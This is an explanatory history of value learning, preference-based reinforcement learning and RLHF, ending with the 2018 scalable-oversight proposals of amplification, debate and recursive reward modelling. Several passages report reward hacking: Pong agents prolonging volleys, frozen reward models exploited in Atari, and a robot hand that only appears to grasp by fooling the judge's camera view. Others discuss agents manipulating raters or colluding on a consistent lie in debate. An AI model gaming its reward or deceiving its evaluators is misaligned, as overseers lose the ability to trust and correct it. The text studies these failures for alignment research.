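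| Case | Ethicist's verdict | Avoiding collisions | Staying in lane | Driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 |

GenEth starts with a rule that counts every action as preferable to every other, and tightens it until it no longer supports any wrong verdict. After the first case, an action is preferable if it is at most 1 point worse for the driver's autonomy. This rule fails on the second case, where the right action, taking control, is 2 points worse for autonomy. The program therefore adds an alternative, so that an action is preferable if it is at least 1 point better for staying in lane, or at most 1 point worse for both staying in lane and autonomy. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts,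 the ethicist has to name a feature that separates them or use a finer scale.

Six cases produced a rule with five alternatives. One alternative favours stopping a speeding driver unless this would put someone in danger, which protects a driver who is rushing a passenger to hospital. But if a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a person, steering back is better for lane-keeping, while leaving the driver alone is better for preventing harm. Either advantage is enough for the rule to prefer an action, so it ranks each action above the other. None of the six cases had put these duties in conflict. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the rule. Because the rule is written out, a reader can find such gaps before they arise on the road.

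They put 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, and medical care to five ethicists, whose answers matched GenEth's 88 percent of the time. On every question, a majority agreed with GenEth. But about 60 percent of the questions came from cases GenEth had learned from, and one of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with it every time. The other four agreed with it 85 percent of the time.

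### Values as hidden facts

GenEth needs the ethicists' verdicts before the machine acts. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, wanted an agent that could keep learning about ethics while it acted. They used a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that can't observe everything about its situation, and made the correct utility function one of the things it can't observe. Like Dewey's value learner, the agent assigns a probability to each candidate utility function and asks a question when the benefit of the answer outweighs the drawback of asking.

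Armstrong had pointed out that an agent might avoid information that would give it a harder goal. Abel and colleagues fix the correct utility function from the start, so the agent gains nothing by doing this. As in Dewey's design, this protection depends on how accurately the designers describe how people's answers relate to their values.

One of Abel and colleagues' two test problems is the Burning Room. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that is on fire, and the robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. The short route goes through the fire and probably destroys the robot. They value it at 6.5 if the person puts the object first and −11 if the person puts the robot first. A slower route round the fire is worth 5.7 either way, and asking subtracts 0.5. They conclude that the robot should ask, but on these figures that is right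 only if the robot is between about 63 and 97 percent sure that the object comes first. Below that range it should take the slow route without asking, and above it the short route.

They also listed problems that the model leaves open, including who should teach the agent and what it should do when its teachers disagree. They suggested either making one person responsible for all the teaching or having the agent maximise some combination of everyone's preferences, but did not specify which combination.

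### Rewards from stories

In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* (2016), Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed stories as another source of values, because stories show how people expect each other to behave and almost anyone can write one. *Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, describes how their system, Quixote, turns stories into rewards. It groups sentences with similar meanings into events, discards sentences that fit no group, and learns the orders in which events can happen. It then builds a tree in which every path is one acceptable story. The agent earns a reward for reaching the next event on a path, and the reward is larger for events that appear in more of the stories. The agent then moves along the tree, so it can't collect the same reward again by walking in and out of a building. This removes the positive circuits that trapped Knox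 and Stone's cars.

In a small simulated town, the agent had to bring medicine home and could either buy it or steal it. Harrison and colleagues wrote 213 stories themselves and matched the events to the agent's actions by hand. The agent learned to get a prescription, withdraw money and buy the medicine. When both attempts to get a prescription failed, it bought a weaker drug. People watched it alongside an agent rewarded only for getting home with medicine. They judged Quixote's agent more humanlike in 74 of 108 comparisons, and the other agent in 20. But humanlike behaviour isn't necessarily good. The agent avoided theft because the stories described purchases, and a collection of heist stories would have rewarded it for stealing.

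### The missing norms

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (2017), Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz objected to the idea that machines could learn ethics by inverse reinforcement learning. People judge an action partly by the reasons for it and by what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A robot in a queue may have to explain that it is waiting for a ticket, or that this is how queues work. A robot that has only inferred a reward from people's behaviour has no explicit norm, such as "do not push in", that it could cite or that someone could correct.

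A machine that learns from people's behaviour will also copy their bad behaviour. In one example, a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to a shopper, and getting caught stealing it carries a penalty of 100. Buying the trinket gives a reward of 30, and stealing it gives an expected reward of 60 − 100q, where q is the chance of getting caught. When q is below 30 percent, a shopper who only maximises expected reward will steal, and a machine that learns from such shoppers will too.

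*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) tested a case in which the demonstrations were perfect. A care robot had to help a person if and only if the person's latest signal was consent. The robot's state recorded a signal only at the moment the person gave it. After inverse reinforcement learning, the robot did the wrong thing in 30 to 70 percent of steps in each of 500 trials, a range centred on the 50 percent expected from guessing.

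Designers could add the person's latest signal to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues answer that this would require knowing in advance which past events matter, which is almost the same as knowing the norm. They accept that a learner, such as a recurrent neural network, might develop a suitable memory of its own. Language models already take earlier parts of a conversation into account, so the consent example is weak evidence against training them on human judgements. The objection about accountability still applies, because a reward model returns a score without a reason.

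Kroll's *Accountability in Computer Systems* places responsibility on the people who create, operate and control a system. Those people still need some way to find out why the system acted as it did. Arnold and colleagues proposed a hybrid agent that stores norms in a logical language and maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy them. Designers would not have to write every norm by hand, because the agent could also learn them from instructions in ordinary language or infer them from people's behaviour.

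AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) continues in this direction, describing a method that gives each norm its own objective. An earlier version punished violations with penalties that engineers tuned by trial and error. This was awkward when norms conflicted, and the earlier version needed retraining whenever a norm changed. However, Arnold and Scheutz point out in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that a rigid reading of a norm often misses its purpose.

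### Letting models of people vote

Ethicists disagree about what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail, but the car still has to act. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed that it act on a vote among models of real people's preferences. The data came from Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors which of two groups such a car should spare. It had collected 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

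Their method describes each possible outcome by features such as the number and ages of the victims. It learns how much weight each voter gives to each feature, then averages the weights across voters. In a dilemma, the car chooses the outcome that scores highest under the averaged weights. Noothigattu and colleagues meant this only for cases that no technical solution or legal rule had resolved.

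Voting rules often pick different winners. *Plurality* picks the option with the most first-choice votes, while the *Borda count* gives each option points for its place in every voter's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that under their summary model, all the common rules accept the same option, the one with the highest typical utility. But the model treats disagreement as random variation around a single set of values, which may not describe how people really disagree.

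Suppose people ask a chatbot whether to leave their jobs. It can give frank advice, list arguments on both sides, or decline to answer.

| Group | Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Frank advice | Both sides | Decline |
| B | 15% | Frank advice | Decline | Both sides |
| C | 45% | Both sides | Decline | Frank advice |

Developers collect equal numbers of judgements on each pair of three answers, which give frank advice, list both sides or decline, and fit one reward model to all the judgements. People prefer frank advice to either alternative 55 percent of the time, and prefer listing both sides to declining 85 percent of the time. When every pair is compared equally often, the usual fitting method ranks answers by their total wins, as the Borda count does. It gives listing both sides a reward of about 0.28, frank advice 0 and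 declining −0.71. The model therefore predicts that 57 percent of people would choose the list over frank advice, when only 45 percent would.

Plurality voting would pick frank advice, and so would the reward model if the developers had left out the refusal. The list may be a reasonable compromise, since only 15 percent of people put it last. But it wins because of the fitting formula and the choice of answers to compare, and the developers may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule. A chatbot could avoid the problem in private conversations by learning a separate model for each user, as Cobot did, but a car that must hit one of two groups has to settle on one answer.

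Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found that averaging people's weights also gives minorities less than their share. In their model, a minority of 30 percent that disagrees with the majority about half of all possible pairs wins about 26 percent of those disputes. If the two groups disagree about five-sixths of all pairs, the figure falls to about 13 percent. These figures assume that everyone reports their weights honestly. The majority can also exaggerate its weights to cancel out the minority's, and whenever neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide would give the minority its 30 percent and remove the incentive to lie, but few people would want a lottery to decide whom a car hits.

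### Preferences and values

Even a fair way of combining preferences would leave open whether preferences are the right thing to combine. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) recounts that Moral Machine's creators at first meant only to describe what people would choose. Using the same data to decide what a car should do requires a further argument that the popular choice is the right one, or at least the best available substitute for it.

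Noothigattu and colleagues warned that if people prefer saving a young patient to an old one 90 percent of the time, it doesn't follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society. Reward models similarly convert how often people prefer something into how much reward it gets. If nearly everyone slightly prefers answers with a tidy layout, while a small majority cares deeply about answers that admit uncertainty, the tidy layout gets the larger reward.

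*New paper* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarises Kaj Sotala's argument that preference is not an adequate definition of human values. People can want things they don't like having, for example, and their current preferences don't show how their values would develop in new circumstances. Sotala proposed that values are mental representations that encode the brain's value function, which estimates how much future reward to expect. This would give a machine something more specific to look for, but it would be much harder to observe than a choice between two answers.

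Moral theories, like people's preferences, are hard to combine. *Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty* considers an agent that scores each action under several theories and adds up the scores, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. This works if the theories share a scale, but often there is no clear way to construct one. Without one, changing a theory's units so that its scores double also doubles its influence.

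### What RLHF took over

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training agents with learned reward models. They set aside these questions of whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade off different users' preferences, calling them the *preference payload*. They argued that their method would work with any answer to them, given enough feedback. This is plausible for one agent with one user, the case they were considering. But when developers fit a single reward model to many people's judgements, the method itself combines those judgements in a particular way, as in the chatbot example.

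RLHF for language models usually fitted one reward model to the pooled judgements of many paid workers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced the assumptions behind this practice in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. Philosophy and economics supplied the ideas that people have preferences and that numbers can measure them. Control theory, developed for machinery such as motors and reactors, supplied methods designed for a stable reward and a definite best solution. Those methods suit a controller that must minimise energy use, but people's preferences change over time, and people also have preferences about their own preferences and each other's. Some behavioural economists doubt that preferences exist as separate things, and think the word may cover a mixture of habits, duties and social rules. For example, a worker who picks the more polite of two answers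 may be following a rule about politeness that they don't personally care about.

Lambert and colleagues also observed that companies had rarely released their reward models or tested them rigorously. Outsiders could therefore examine a finished chatbot, but usually not the model of human judgement used to train it.

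## 2011 to 2018: learning from comparisons between behaviours

The reward models behind chatbots usually learn from comparisons between answers. Researchers first developed this kind of training, *preference-based reinforcement learning*, on simulated robots and video games. In the earliest experiments, a program answered a few dozen questions about which of two behaviours was better. By 2017, people who knew nothing about the algorithm were answering thousands of these questions.

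### Why compare instead of score

TAMER's trainers had to rate each action as they watched, and MacGlashan and colleagues found that such ratings depend on how well the learner usually does. Comparing two behaviours doesn't require a fixed scale, because a trainer who becomes stricter will judge both more harshly and usually still prefer the same one.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reported that the human judges they worked with found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They did not run a controlled test of this, but they did test whether an algorithm learns better from comparisons or from exact scores, with a program supplying both. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari video games,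 neither was consistently better.

Comparing behaviours is also easier for the teacher than demonstrating them. An engineer might want a swarm of small robots to spread out through a building, but not know how any single robot should move. The engineer can't demonstrate the right movements or write a reward for them, but can still see which of two attempts covered more of the building. The first researchers in this field had swarms in mind as their application.

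### The first methods

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a simulated robot showed an expert one complete run at a time, and the expert ranked each run against earlier ones. The algorithm sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into fewer than 1,000 typical situations and described each run by the share of time spent in each situation. It then looked for weights on the situations that reproduced the expert's ranking. The robot used these weights to estimate how much the expert would like a run, so it could try many policies by itself and show the expert only the most promising one. Situations it had never met had a weight of zero, so the estimate did not reward finding them. The algorithm therefore added a bonus for runs that differed from those the expert had seen.

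In a maze, the robot reached the far end after showing the expert 39 runs on average. The same kind of search took 140 runs when it used the expert's judgement of every policy instead of an estimate of that judgement.

In *APRIL* (2012), the same researchers replaced the novelty bonus with a calculation of how useful the expert's next answer would be. They considered all the weights that fitted the answers so far, and gave each candidate run the score

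E[max(value of the candidate, value of the best run so far)],

where E is the average over those weights. Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely, and the best run so far is worth 5 under both. A safe candidate is worth 5.5 under both, so its score is 5.5. A bold candidate is worth 9 under one set and 2 under the other. Its average value is also 5.5, but its score is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, because the expert can keep the old run if the new one is worse. APRIL uses an approximation of this score, since the exact average would take too long to compute.

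Akrour and colleagues compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on the mountain car problem. Inverse reinforcement learning began with an expert's demonstration and found the best policy after 7 rounds on average. APRIL had no demonstration and caught up after 15 rounds. Its only feedback in each round was whether the new run was better than the best one so far.

A complete run can be long and hard to judge, so *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used pairs of short clips, usually of 10 to 20 steps. The two clips began from the same state, and an expert picked the one closer to the intended behaviour. The algorithm assigned probabilities to possible target policies and updated them after each answer. It had two ways of choosing questions. One drew two policies according to the current probabilities and looked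 for a starting state from which they would behave differently. The other picked the question whose answer would change the probabilities most on average, which took about ten times as much computation.

On mountain car, the agent learned as much from 50 questions chosen in the second way as from more than 500 random ones. Random questions often showed two nearly identical clips, from which the algorithm learned little. But on two of the four test problems, choosing the questions carefully helped only slightly.

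Comparisons can also leave some pairs unranked. In 2009 Zhao and colleagues built a simulation of chemotherapy in which a patient's death carried a reward of −60, a figure that would be hard to defend to a doctor. In 2012 other researchers avoided such numbers by ranking courses of treatment against each other. One course ranked above another if only its patient survived, or if both patients survived and its patient did better on tumour size or side effects and no worse on the other measure. They left most other pairs unranked. A program learned from these partial rankings which of four doses to give at each stage. In a test on 200 simulated patients, fewer died under the program's choices than under any fixed dose.

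All these experiments used a program in place of a human expert, so they showed that an algorithm could learn from comparisons, but not that people would give useful ones.

### From choices to rewards

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, fitted a neural network that predicts a reward for each step of behaviour. To connect these rewards to people's choices, they used a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, then

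P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. This is the formula Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, but limited to two routes. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the choices people made. The penalty for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the person's choice. If the network gave the first clip a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picks that clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. The network can reduce the larger penalty by raising the rewards it predicts for the second clip or lowering those for the first. People don't have to say which moment in a clip decided their choice. Over many comparisons, the network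 learns to predict higher rewards for the kinds of moment that keep appearing in preferred clips.

People sometimes press the wrong key even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10 percent of answers are random. This lowers a prediction of 73 percent to about 71 and keeps every prediction between 5 and 95 percent, which limits the effect of a single mistake on the network.

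Only the difference between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 73 percent. If the clips are equally long, adding the same amount to the reward for every step changes none of the predictions, so the comparisons can't show which amount is right. In a task that ends, adding a large enough amount could make the agent avoid finishing, and subtracting one could make it rush to finish, as praise and blame could in Knox and Stone's work. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings from their tasks, making each one continuous episode, because an ending can reveal whether the agent has done well. Removing them also made the unknown amount harmless.

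In theory, learning from comparisons instead of scores needn't take many more trials. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns from comparisons with the same guarantee on the number of trials as one that observes each run's total reward. The proof assumes that people's choices follow a Bradley-Terry-type formula. In practice, a single choice doesn't show how much better the preferred clip is. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, note that a judge who always picks the higher reward gives the same answer for 11 against 10 as for 100 against 10. The network can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to link the two clips through clips with rewards in between.

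### The experiments of 2017

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the agent acts and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains its policy to maximise predicted reward. The second cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks one, declares a tie or says they can't tell. The third refits the reward model to the growing set of answers, and the policy then trains on the model's new predictions. The agent doesn't have to wait for the person's answers, which usually took three to five seconds each.

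The team trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. This resembles Wilson and colleagues' first method, but in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues later went back to random pairs.

Most of the judges were contractors who were given a short description of each task. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which "better things happen", with an explanation of what that meant for each robot or game. The researchers judged the last three tasks below, which had no existing reward function.

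| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | As good as or better than training on the true score in some games, much worse in others |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | It flipped, landed upright and repeated the flip consistently |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | It learned to move forward on one leg |
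| Staying level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | About 1,300 | It stayed almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time. People could evaluate the result only by watching the videos, because there was no true reward to compare it with.

For the robots and games that had a reward function, the team also had a program answer the comparisons according to the true reward. On the robots, training with 1,400 of these simulated comparisons worked slightly better than training with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually comes before success, much as reward shaping does. On most robot tasks, people's comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. People did better than the program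 with a four-legged robot, apparently because the team had asked them to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

The Atari results were more mixed. In Q*bert, where a character changes the colour of blocks by jumping on them, agents trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, an agent trained with the same algorithm on the true score rarely overtook other cars by chance, so it learned little. The contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better.

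Most parts of this method already existed. The cycle of showing behaviour, asking for a comparison and revising an estimate came from Akrour and colleagues, and the short clips came from Wilson and colleagues. TAMER had already used a learned model of a person's feedback. The 2017 advance was mainly in scale. The reward model was a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features, which could work directly from a game's images and handle more complicated simulated robots. The judges were also real people. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues, but needed less than ten times as much human time because their clips were short.

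The reward model could score the agent's behaviour without a person present, so people judged less than 1 percent of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing for one game cost about $25, and that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Since these costs were already similar, they saw little benefit in reducing the number of comparisons further.

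### Reward models that stop learning

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, before the agent had learned much. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike any in those early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they kept up extremely long volleys, repeating the same movements.

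Ibarz and colleagues studied this problem on nine Atari games. Their agents first learned to imitate an expert's demonstrations and then improved through comparisons. The demonstrations helped because an agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so it learns little from a judge's choice between them. In two games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. With demonstrations, about 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

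For the main test, the team took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not play significantly better in any game, and it played much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though a finished reward model should have made the task easier than one that was still learning. In these three games the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed. Everitt and colleagues had described this pattern a year earlier as the likely result of training on a partly false reward.

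The errors were in what the reward model had inferred from the comparisons, not in the comparisons themselves, which a program had made from the game's own score. Part of the problem was timing. The models' predictions matched the score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and agents could exploit rewards predicted at slightly the wrong moment.

If the reward model keeps learning, it usually stops rewarding such tricks. Once an agent uses a trick often, clips of it appear among the comparisons, the judge prefers clips of proper play, and the model learns to predict less reward for the trick. Ibarz and colleagues still saw the score drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained errors, but they found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. They concluded that continuing feedback is effective against reward hacking in Atari games. This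 feedback works only if the judge can see that the trick is bad.

### When the judge is wrong

Simulated judges let researchers run many experiments quickly, but Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, call it unrealistic to simulate people as having perfect preferences. For example, the contractors who worked for Ibarz and colleagues disagreed with the game score in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, apparently by mistake. When the team added errors at this rate to the simulated comparisons, the agents' performance hardly changed in most games, but it became much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

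Other disagreements were deliberate. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive. The game's score doesn't penalise deaths, so the contractors had taught a different goal, though perhaps a more natural one. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agents sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit when play restarted.

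The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. Such encouragement had helped in Enduro in 2017, but here it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent kept repeating a fruitless behaviour. Trainers' praise had produced similar loops in Knox and Stone's experiments.

A judge can also be mistaken about what is happening in a clip. *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017), OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work, described a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. More comparisons from the same camera would not have corrected this, because the judge would have kept preferring clips in which the hand seemed to succeed. A view from another angle would have exposed the trick,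 but someone would first have had to suspect that the judge needed one.

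## 2018: three proposals for judging what people cannot judge unaided

Amodei and colleagues easily fixed the problem of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges estimate depth. But they warned that their method works only as well as the judge's idea of correct behaviour. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had trained agents on tasks where people could recognise good behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, such as a backflip. In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three proposals for tasks where people can't reliably recognise good work either.

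Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described tasks that people cannot judge unaided as "beyond human scale". One example is designing a public transport system. Developers could wait to see how well each design worked, but that would take about ten years each time. They could use a quicker measure, such as passengers' reported satisfaction, but a capable agent might learn to manipulate people into giving high ratings. More time, the main need in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, might not be enough for people to judge these tasks well. In all three proposals, AI systems help the person whose judgement trains the agent.

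### Iterated amplification

Someone who can't solve a hard problem may still know how to divide it up. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person could consider attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Dividing these further eventually produces questions a person can answer alone, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. There are far too many for a person to work through, so the method trains an agent to help.

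Four processes run at the same time:

1. A person takes a question, asks the current agent a series of subquestions, and uses the replies to write an answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's choices of what to ask and how to combine the replies.
3. This imitator takes the person's place and answers many more questions with the agent's help.
4. The agent trains on the resulting questions and answers, and learns to answer directly without asking subquestions.

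At first the agent's replies are useless, so the person can only answer easy questions. The agent learns to copy those answers, which lets it help the person answer slightly harder questions, and so on. The person with helpers should always do a little better than the agent alone, so the agent always has something to learn.

One of the paper's test problems shows how this builds up. The same shuffle is repeated on 64 cards, so a card in a given position always moves to the same new position. To find where a card ends up after 13 shuffles, the agent can be asked two easier questions: where the card is after six shuffles, and where a card starting from there is after six more. Looking up the 13th shuffle then gives the answer. Questions about two or three shuffles need only look-ups. Once the agent has learned to answer those, it can help with four to seven shuffles, then with eight to 15,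 and eventually with 63, without anyone having to supply correct answers to the harder questions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles of this kind, using a hand-written program instead of a person to divide the questions. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, while amplification used the dividing program only 6,000 to 24,000 times, so experts might need to give relatively little guidance. But there were known ways to divide the puzzles, so the tests don't show whether people can divide real problems.

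Amplification resembles the way AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned the board game Go. The program searched for a better move than its neural network would have chosen alone, then trained the network on the result. The rules of Go determine who has won, but amplification has no outside score. Its goal is implicit in how the person combines the answers. For example, someone comparing two transport systems has to weigh cost against usefulness, and the agent learns these value judgements along with the facts. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, amplification doesn't require a model of how people's mistakes relate to their goals, though the agent may copy the mistakes.

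The main assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the agent can do better than a single copy. Even if ten copies together do only 10 percent better than one, the agent can still learn from them. Christiano and colleagues point out that organisations often outperform individuals, even though their members may have rivalries that copies of an agent would not have.

Small errors could still add up. In the card puzzle, a question about many shuffles depends on two answers from the level below. If errors were independent and the agent was right 99 percent of the time at one level, it would be right 98 percent of the time at the next and 85 percent four levels above the first. In the tests, accuracy fell only slightly from one level to the next. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which, as an extra safeguard, the person also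 inspects the model as it changes, with the model's help.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest between two agents. Both answer the same question, and they may give the same answer. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so they have no reason to help each other mislead the judge. A single neural network can improve by debating itself. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

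The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false answer will usually conflict with other facts, and the opponent only has to expose one conflict that the judge can understand. If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy for both agents.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The agents follow one line of objections until one of them has no convincing reply. This keeps the debate short, because they don't have to list everything in favour of each place.

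Irving and colleagues show how this works for counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge can add but only has time to check whether one number is prime. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but Alice claims there are 19. She then has to divide the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 19, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

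| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for its two halves | Half that Bob disputes | True count for that half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 | 7 |
| 33–64 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 | 3 |
| 49–64 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 | 1 |
| 49–56 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 | 0 |
| 49–52 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 | 0 |
| 51–52 | 1 and 0 | 51 | 0 |

Alice now claims that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 = 3 × 17, and Bob wins. If Alice had told the truth from the beginning, every count would have been right, leaving Bob nothing to expose. For numbers up to about a billion, 30 rounds would be enough.

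### What a judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out how far debate could extend the range of problems a judge can decide. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. In the table, q is a statement that may be true or false, and H accepts or rejects it. Alice argues for the statement by choosing x, and Bob argues against it by choosing y.

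| What the judge does | When the statement counts as true | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | H(q) accepts | P |
| Checks evidence from one agent | For some x, H(q, x) accepts | NP |
| Hears one argument and one reply | For some x and every y, H(q, x, y) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Hears a full debate | For some x₁, every y₁, some x₂, every y₂ and so on, H accepts | PSPACE |

P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once may take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is easy. Giving human feedback on finished work is similar to checking a solution, since the person only has to recognise a good result. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory,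 however long it takes. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go when the number of moves is limited. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score after two champions have finished the game.

The paper proves that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with which perfect debaters will produce the right answer in a polynomial number of statements. The proof is short because, by a textbook result, every PSPACE problem can be written in the form in the last row. Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that works against every reply.

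Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. The analogy assumes that the debaters always find the best argument and the judge never makes a mistake. It therefore suggests that the rules of debate needn't limit what a judge can supervise, but it doesn't show that real agents would learn to be honest or that people would judge them well.

### Doubts about debate

People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. They may also fail to understand the point a debate ends on. Irving and colleagues imagine two agents arguing over a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The agents could narrow their dispute to one step, but the judge might still have to check that step without knowing what its terms mean.

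Debate also follows one line of argument, while many decisions depend on weighing several. An agent can summarise all the evidence and let its opponent challenge any part of the summary. This works for counting primes because the total is the sum of the parts, but it may not work when the evidence combines in more complicated ways. Chance events are another problem, because an agent forecasting an epidemic could choose an unusually lucky outcome at every step. Each step would look plausible, even though the whole forecast was almost impossible.

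To keep agents from learning to deceive as they learn to be convincing, debate relies on each agent's opponent to expose its lies. The two agents must therefore be about equally strong. Rewarding both agents for honesty wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody can define honesty precisely enough in advance, and the agents could agree on a consistent lie. Judges also need to reward an agent for admitting that it doesn't know, as long as it can defend that admission. Otherwise agents will learn to bluff, but if judges accept it too easily, agents will never answer anything.

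*AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, adds that developers might prefer a cheaper but less safe method, because training agents to debate takes more computation than training them to answer directly. The paper's only machine experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a program as the judge. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík and Carey began to work out mathematically when the honest side wins.

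### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues kept the reward model from earlier work on human feedback and added agents to help the user evaluate other agents. Developers train the first agent, A₁, on the user's unaided judgements. A₁ then helps the user evaluate a second agent, A₂, which helps the user evaluate A₃, and so on. Developers might train the agents together or use one model in several roles.

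The main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole book to judge each attempt. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do these jobs, so users can train the assistants with ordinary reward modelling. The user then relies on the assistants' reports to judge each novel.

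The plan makes two assumptions:

- A model can learn what the user intends accurately enough. Leike and colleagues think this is reasonable because most people can learn each other's intentions, and machine learning handles other vague concepts well.
- For many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. A bare "yes" or "no" is an exception, because checking it can be as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation usually makes the answer easier to check.

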